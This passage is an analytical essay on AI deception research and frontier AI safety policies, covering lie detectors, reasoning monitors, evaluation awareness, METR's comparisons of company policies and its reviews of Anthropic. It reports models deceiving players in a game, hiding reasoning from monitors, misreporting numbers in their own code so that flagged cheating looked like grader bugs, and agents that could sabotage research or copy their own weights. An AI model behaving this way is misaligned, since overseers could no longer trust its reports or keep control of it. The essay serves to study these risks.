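Park and colleagues called the existing methods for detecting AI deception "preliminary" and asked governments to fund more research. Some of these methods rely only on a model's behavior. For example, a tester can ask the same question in different words and check the answers for contradictions. But a model can lie consistently, and Park and colleagues warned that training it to pass such checks could make it lie more consistently.

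Other methods look inside the model. A language model represents each sentence it processes as a long list of numbers, and researchers have trained "lie detectors" to tell from these numbers whether the model represents the sentence as true or false. If the model asserts something it represents as false, the detector flags the statement.

Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception. In Hoodwinked, a text game in which a secret killer tries to avoid suspicion, AI players made remarks such as "It's so sad to see that Billy has died" about their victims. These remarks weren't false, but they made players who hadn't seen the murder less likely to identify the killer.

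The survey was too hopeful about the reliability of lie detectors. Park and colleagues mentioned doubts about the early versions but thought a newer method had resolved them. Three years later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a more cautious account of the work at Anthropic. Lindsey's team used to seek a full explanation of how neural networks work, but now concentrates on research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Some of its tools translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similarly turned towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

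The simpler method of reading what a model writes may be becoming less effective. Lindsey worries that models are doing more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

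A model's output can also fool a careful reader. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of tasks that tempt models to cheat, the model rarely seemed to cheat. An automated grader flagged some runs, but the model's explanations were convincing enough that peralice at first blamed bugs in the grader. In fact, the model had misreported the numbers in its own code by enough to matter.

Internal tools already help show that a model has recognised a test. They linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it is hard to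 know how far to discount the audit's results.

### Training models to deceive less

The section that Chen worked on begins with the choice of training tasks. Systems trained to win competitive games tend to learn deception because it helps them win, so Park and colleagues suggest using cooperative games where possible. They think Meta, which chose Diplomacy to study cooperation, could have used a collaborative game for that purpose.

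Deception is harder to reduce in language models. The survey distinguishes truthfulness from honesty: a model is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if what it says matches its internal representation of the world. Developers commonly train models on ratings of their answers by people or other AI systems. This can make answers more truthful, but it can also reward answers that merely sound convincing, and no set of ratings covers every situation.

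Park and colleagues also warn that training for truthfulness could make strategic deception easier. A model might become more truthful by forming a more accurate picture of the world, including what people believe and want, and that would help it deceive them. Park and colleagues therefore want researchers to work on honesty separately from truthfulness.

One method they found promising changes the model's internal activity directly. Researchers identified a pattern associated with truthfulness. When they strengthened it, a model told to lie still answered that Mount Everest is the highest mountain, and when they weakened it, a model asked for a fact replied that the highest mountain is in the United States. A lie about Everest is easy to check, but for claims that nobody can check, developers would need a reliable lie detector to know whether the method had worked.

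*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), a newer survey by a different team, is more pessimistic about capable systems. It concludes that systems with enough ability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when external conditions prompt them to. "Inevitably" is a strong word, but the survey's emphasis on incentives is consistent with the advice from Chen and his co-authors about choosing training tasks.

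Companies have since adopted the related goal of making models behave the same way whether or not they think anyone is testing them. Anthropic includes this goal explicitly in its constitution for Claude, the document that describes how it wants the model to behave. Progress is hard to measure. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn reported that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert harmful behaviour, while adding that awareness reduced it. A model that scores well after honesty training may therefore have become more honest or better at recognising the test.

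## How company safety policies compare, and who should check them

Even a reliable safety test achieves little unless the company has committed to act on the result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows how much companies differ on this. In the first edition, from August 2024, METR compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and identified eight shared elements. The December 2025 edition covers twelve policies. It lists nine elements instead of eight, mainly because METR split the conditions for halting a model into one element for deployment and another for development.

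### What the policies contain

All twelve companies promise some safeguards on the models they deploy. Fewer commit to steps for determining when they need stronger safeguards, or to stopping if they can't provide those safeguards. The table gives METR's counts from December 2025.

| Element | Policies that have it | Policies that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
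| Updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Capability elicitation | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all nine elements in their policies. Cohere, which sells AI to businesses and focuses its policy on risks to them, has four. The list of elements began as a description of what the first three policies had in common, so it was never meant to rank what matters most, and it was unlikely to include anything those three left out.

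Magic and xAI have thresholds but don't commit to capability elicitation. This combination is worrying because both companies rely heavily on quantitative benchmark scores, as METR notes, and testing that makes little effort to draw out a model's capabilities would produce lower scores.

The counts also don't show how firm each commitment is. METR's table counts xAI, OpenAI and Meta equally as having capability thresholds, but in the passage that METR quotes, xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". OpenAI's policy rules out deployment until the safeguards are sufficient, and Meta writes that if a model reaches its critical threshold and the risk can't be mitigated, "we will stop development". xAI could therefore ignore its thresholds without breaking its word, while OpenAI and Meta could not, although they still judge for themselves whether their safeguards are good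 enough.

The companies also label similar abilities differently. OpenAI rates the ability to help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat as "High", one level below its top. Microsoft rates a similar ability, significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled actor, as "Critical", its top level.

The policies also cover different dangers. Most deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only some deal with what METR calls deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' objectives while they monitor it but secretly pursues its own. Google DeepMind's policy lists misalignment as a risk, but METR's summary of the Meta and G42 policies mentions only cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. A policy can therefore include all nine elements without covering the danger that Chen and his co-authors described in 2023.

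### Grading the policies

METR describes its comparison as "descriptive, not prescriptive" and doesn't say which policies are good. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers published the supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

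Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. So a policy can contain all of METR's elements and still get only about a third of the marks.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage, and it may seem unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best existing practice of its competitors on every criterion. Companies could make much of the improvement by copying each other. The largest gap was in governance, where the best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

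The grades also show weaknesses across the industry. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. The thresholds use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Some companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could allow standards to fall together.

Such a percentage depends on the weights and the graders' judgment, and Stelling and colleagues list subjectivity among their study's limitations. They also graded only documents, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The grades are better for finding the promises that nearly all companies avoid, while METR's collection of excerpts is more useful to someone who wants to know exactly what a company has promised or who is drafting a rule.

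Both comparisons are partly out of date. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy in December 2025. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4. Frequent revision is reasonable when technology changes this fast, but it makes commitments easier to weaken. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to distinguish weakening from legitimate adaptation without a log of changes. California now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change.

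### Dangers before release

Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. This matters if, as METR argued in its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a company can endanger the public just by having a powerful AI model. METR contrasted such models with cars, which manufacturers crash-test before sale because the main danger is to the people who will use them.

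A test shortly before release comes too late for several risks. Thieves could steal an unreleased model's weights, and employees could misuse the model in secret. An agent working inside the company could sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers, possibly even during training. METR added that training is harder to undo than deployment. A company can switch off a public service, but a trained model's weights can still be stolen even if nobody uses them.

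METR therefore wanted companies to forecast what their next models would be able to do, and to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wanted them to secure the weights before developing more powerful models and to give whistleblowers much stronger protections. It still considered testing before release necessary. METR drew a comparison with research on dangerous pathogens, where strict security applies long before there is any product. This supports the point about theft well but the point about agents less well, since a pathogen doesn't have access to the laboratory's computers.

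METR also wanted companies to tell the public more, including about unreleased models. It conceded that disclosure can conflict with security, since thieves are less likely to target a model they don't know exists. In June 2025 it returned to the subject in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which it described as preliminary and below its usual publication standard. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, METR acknowledged that disclosure could leak competitive information and give developers a reason not to look for risks. It proposed tiered disclosure, with some information going only to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Tiers would help with leaks but do less about the incentive not to look, because a company may fear a regulator's reaction as much as the public's.

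### Chen's case for mandatory policies

Chen has made few arguments about safety policies under his own name, and the main one is in a joint paper. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Chinese regulators require developers to maintain frontier safety policies and to test for catastrophic risks. Chen is one of four authors who contributed equally. He gave Oxford as his affiliation, so the paper represents neither METR nor Cal OES. The topic fits the interest in China he lists as a MATS mentor.

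In February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency response into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues argue that a developer's safety policy would fit into the first two. For prevention, the developer would announce its tests, its thresholds and the security measures that apply at each threshold. For monitoring, it would run the tests at set intervals. They compare such a policy to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes.

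China already requires security assessments before the release of public generative AI services, but Zhang and colleagues say its rules mainly target content and security problems, not catastrophes. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a voluntary model framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Its prescribed tests include the biology part of WMDP, the benchmark that Chen almost certainly helped write. DeepSeek has also reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, without publishing the results.

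The proposal makes sense as a way to introduce safety policies without creating a new regulatory system. But Western companies' policies show that a law that only required companies to have a policy could produce one as loose as xAI's. Zhang and colleagues want policies to state tests, thresholds and responses, which would rule out the emptiest documents. Someone would still have to judge whether the thresholds were set at the right level and whether the company had tested its models properly.

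### METR's reviews of Anthropic

That judgment could come from an outside assessor, an independent organisation that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims. METR has done this most visibly for Anthropic, and its reviews have become more critical. In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote that the evidence was "generally clearly represented", with some exceptions.

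Two months later METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk that automated AI research speeds up AI development beyond what people can manage. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration at an earlier stage. Anthropic's conclusion could still have been true despite these flaws in the argument for it.

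By November the acceleration was the main issue. Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI, rather than extra computing power, is plausibly the cause.

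Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

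The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own estimate for October was also about two, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3. No assessor could say with confidence which side of the threshold Anthropic was on in the summer. A sharp threshold still gives a company a reason to describe 1.97 as "not yet" two, and only someone with access to the private report could point out what the public wording left out. Cotra notes that in the week of METR's review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. In an amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

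### How independent METR is

SE Gyges questions METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), citing social ties between the organisations, staffing, and access that Anthropic can revoke. METR's findings from November, after the essay appeared, show that it is willing to contradict Anthropic in public on an important point. But they don't fully resolve the objection about social ties, because people who share a background may agree too easily on which questions to ask, even if they report the answers honestly.

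The problem with access is easier to demonstrate. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models as done without any company involvement, and those of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships. METR takes no money from AI companies, but a company that disliked a review could still decline to take part in the next.

Companies can also control what METR publishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions. They call the review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Even an unused veto makes published reviews less informative,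 because readers can't be sure that the company would have allowed a harsher one.

METR had much better access for the assessment of research acceleration it published in November. Anthropic supplied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let METR interview staff. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which suggests that the access changed their minds.

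Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. It also disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing ways to accelerate AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying. But the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgment on evidence that experts might read differently.

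METR has been fairly open about these limits. After reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, it said its own practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". The reviews are therefore most useful for catching weak reasoning and careless wording when a company is broadly cooperating, and they offer much less protection against a company that hides things.

Independent evaluators also have limited capacity. A statement reproduced in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* describes METR and other independent organisations as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development, struggling to build tests fast enough or even to read all the developers' safety claims. Money alone may not solve this, since METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR also reported two security incidents that year, one in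 which attackers stole a key for using public models and another in which attackers probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but such incidents give companies a legitimate reason to be careful about what they share.

In October 2026, METR proposed embedding assessors within the companies. An assessor who can see the original data is harder to mislead than one who reads a finished report. But working alongside a company's staff could strengthen the social ties that SE Gyges worries about. The company could also presumably end the arrangement unless a law or contract prevented it.

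Mowshowitz instead supports a suggestion by the writer Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, and it could give officials evidence that the public can't see. Congress would still need people able to interpret that evidence, and METR's staff are among the few outsiders who have worked with such data.
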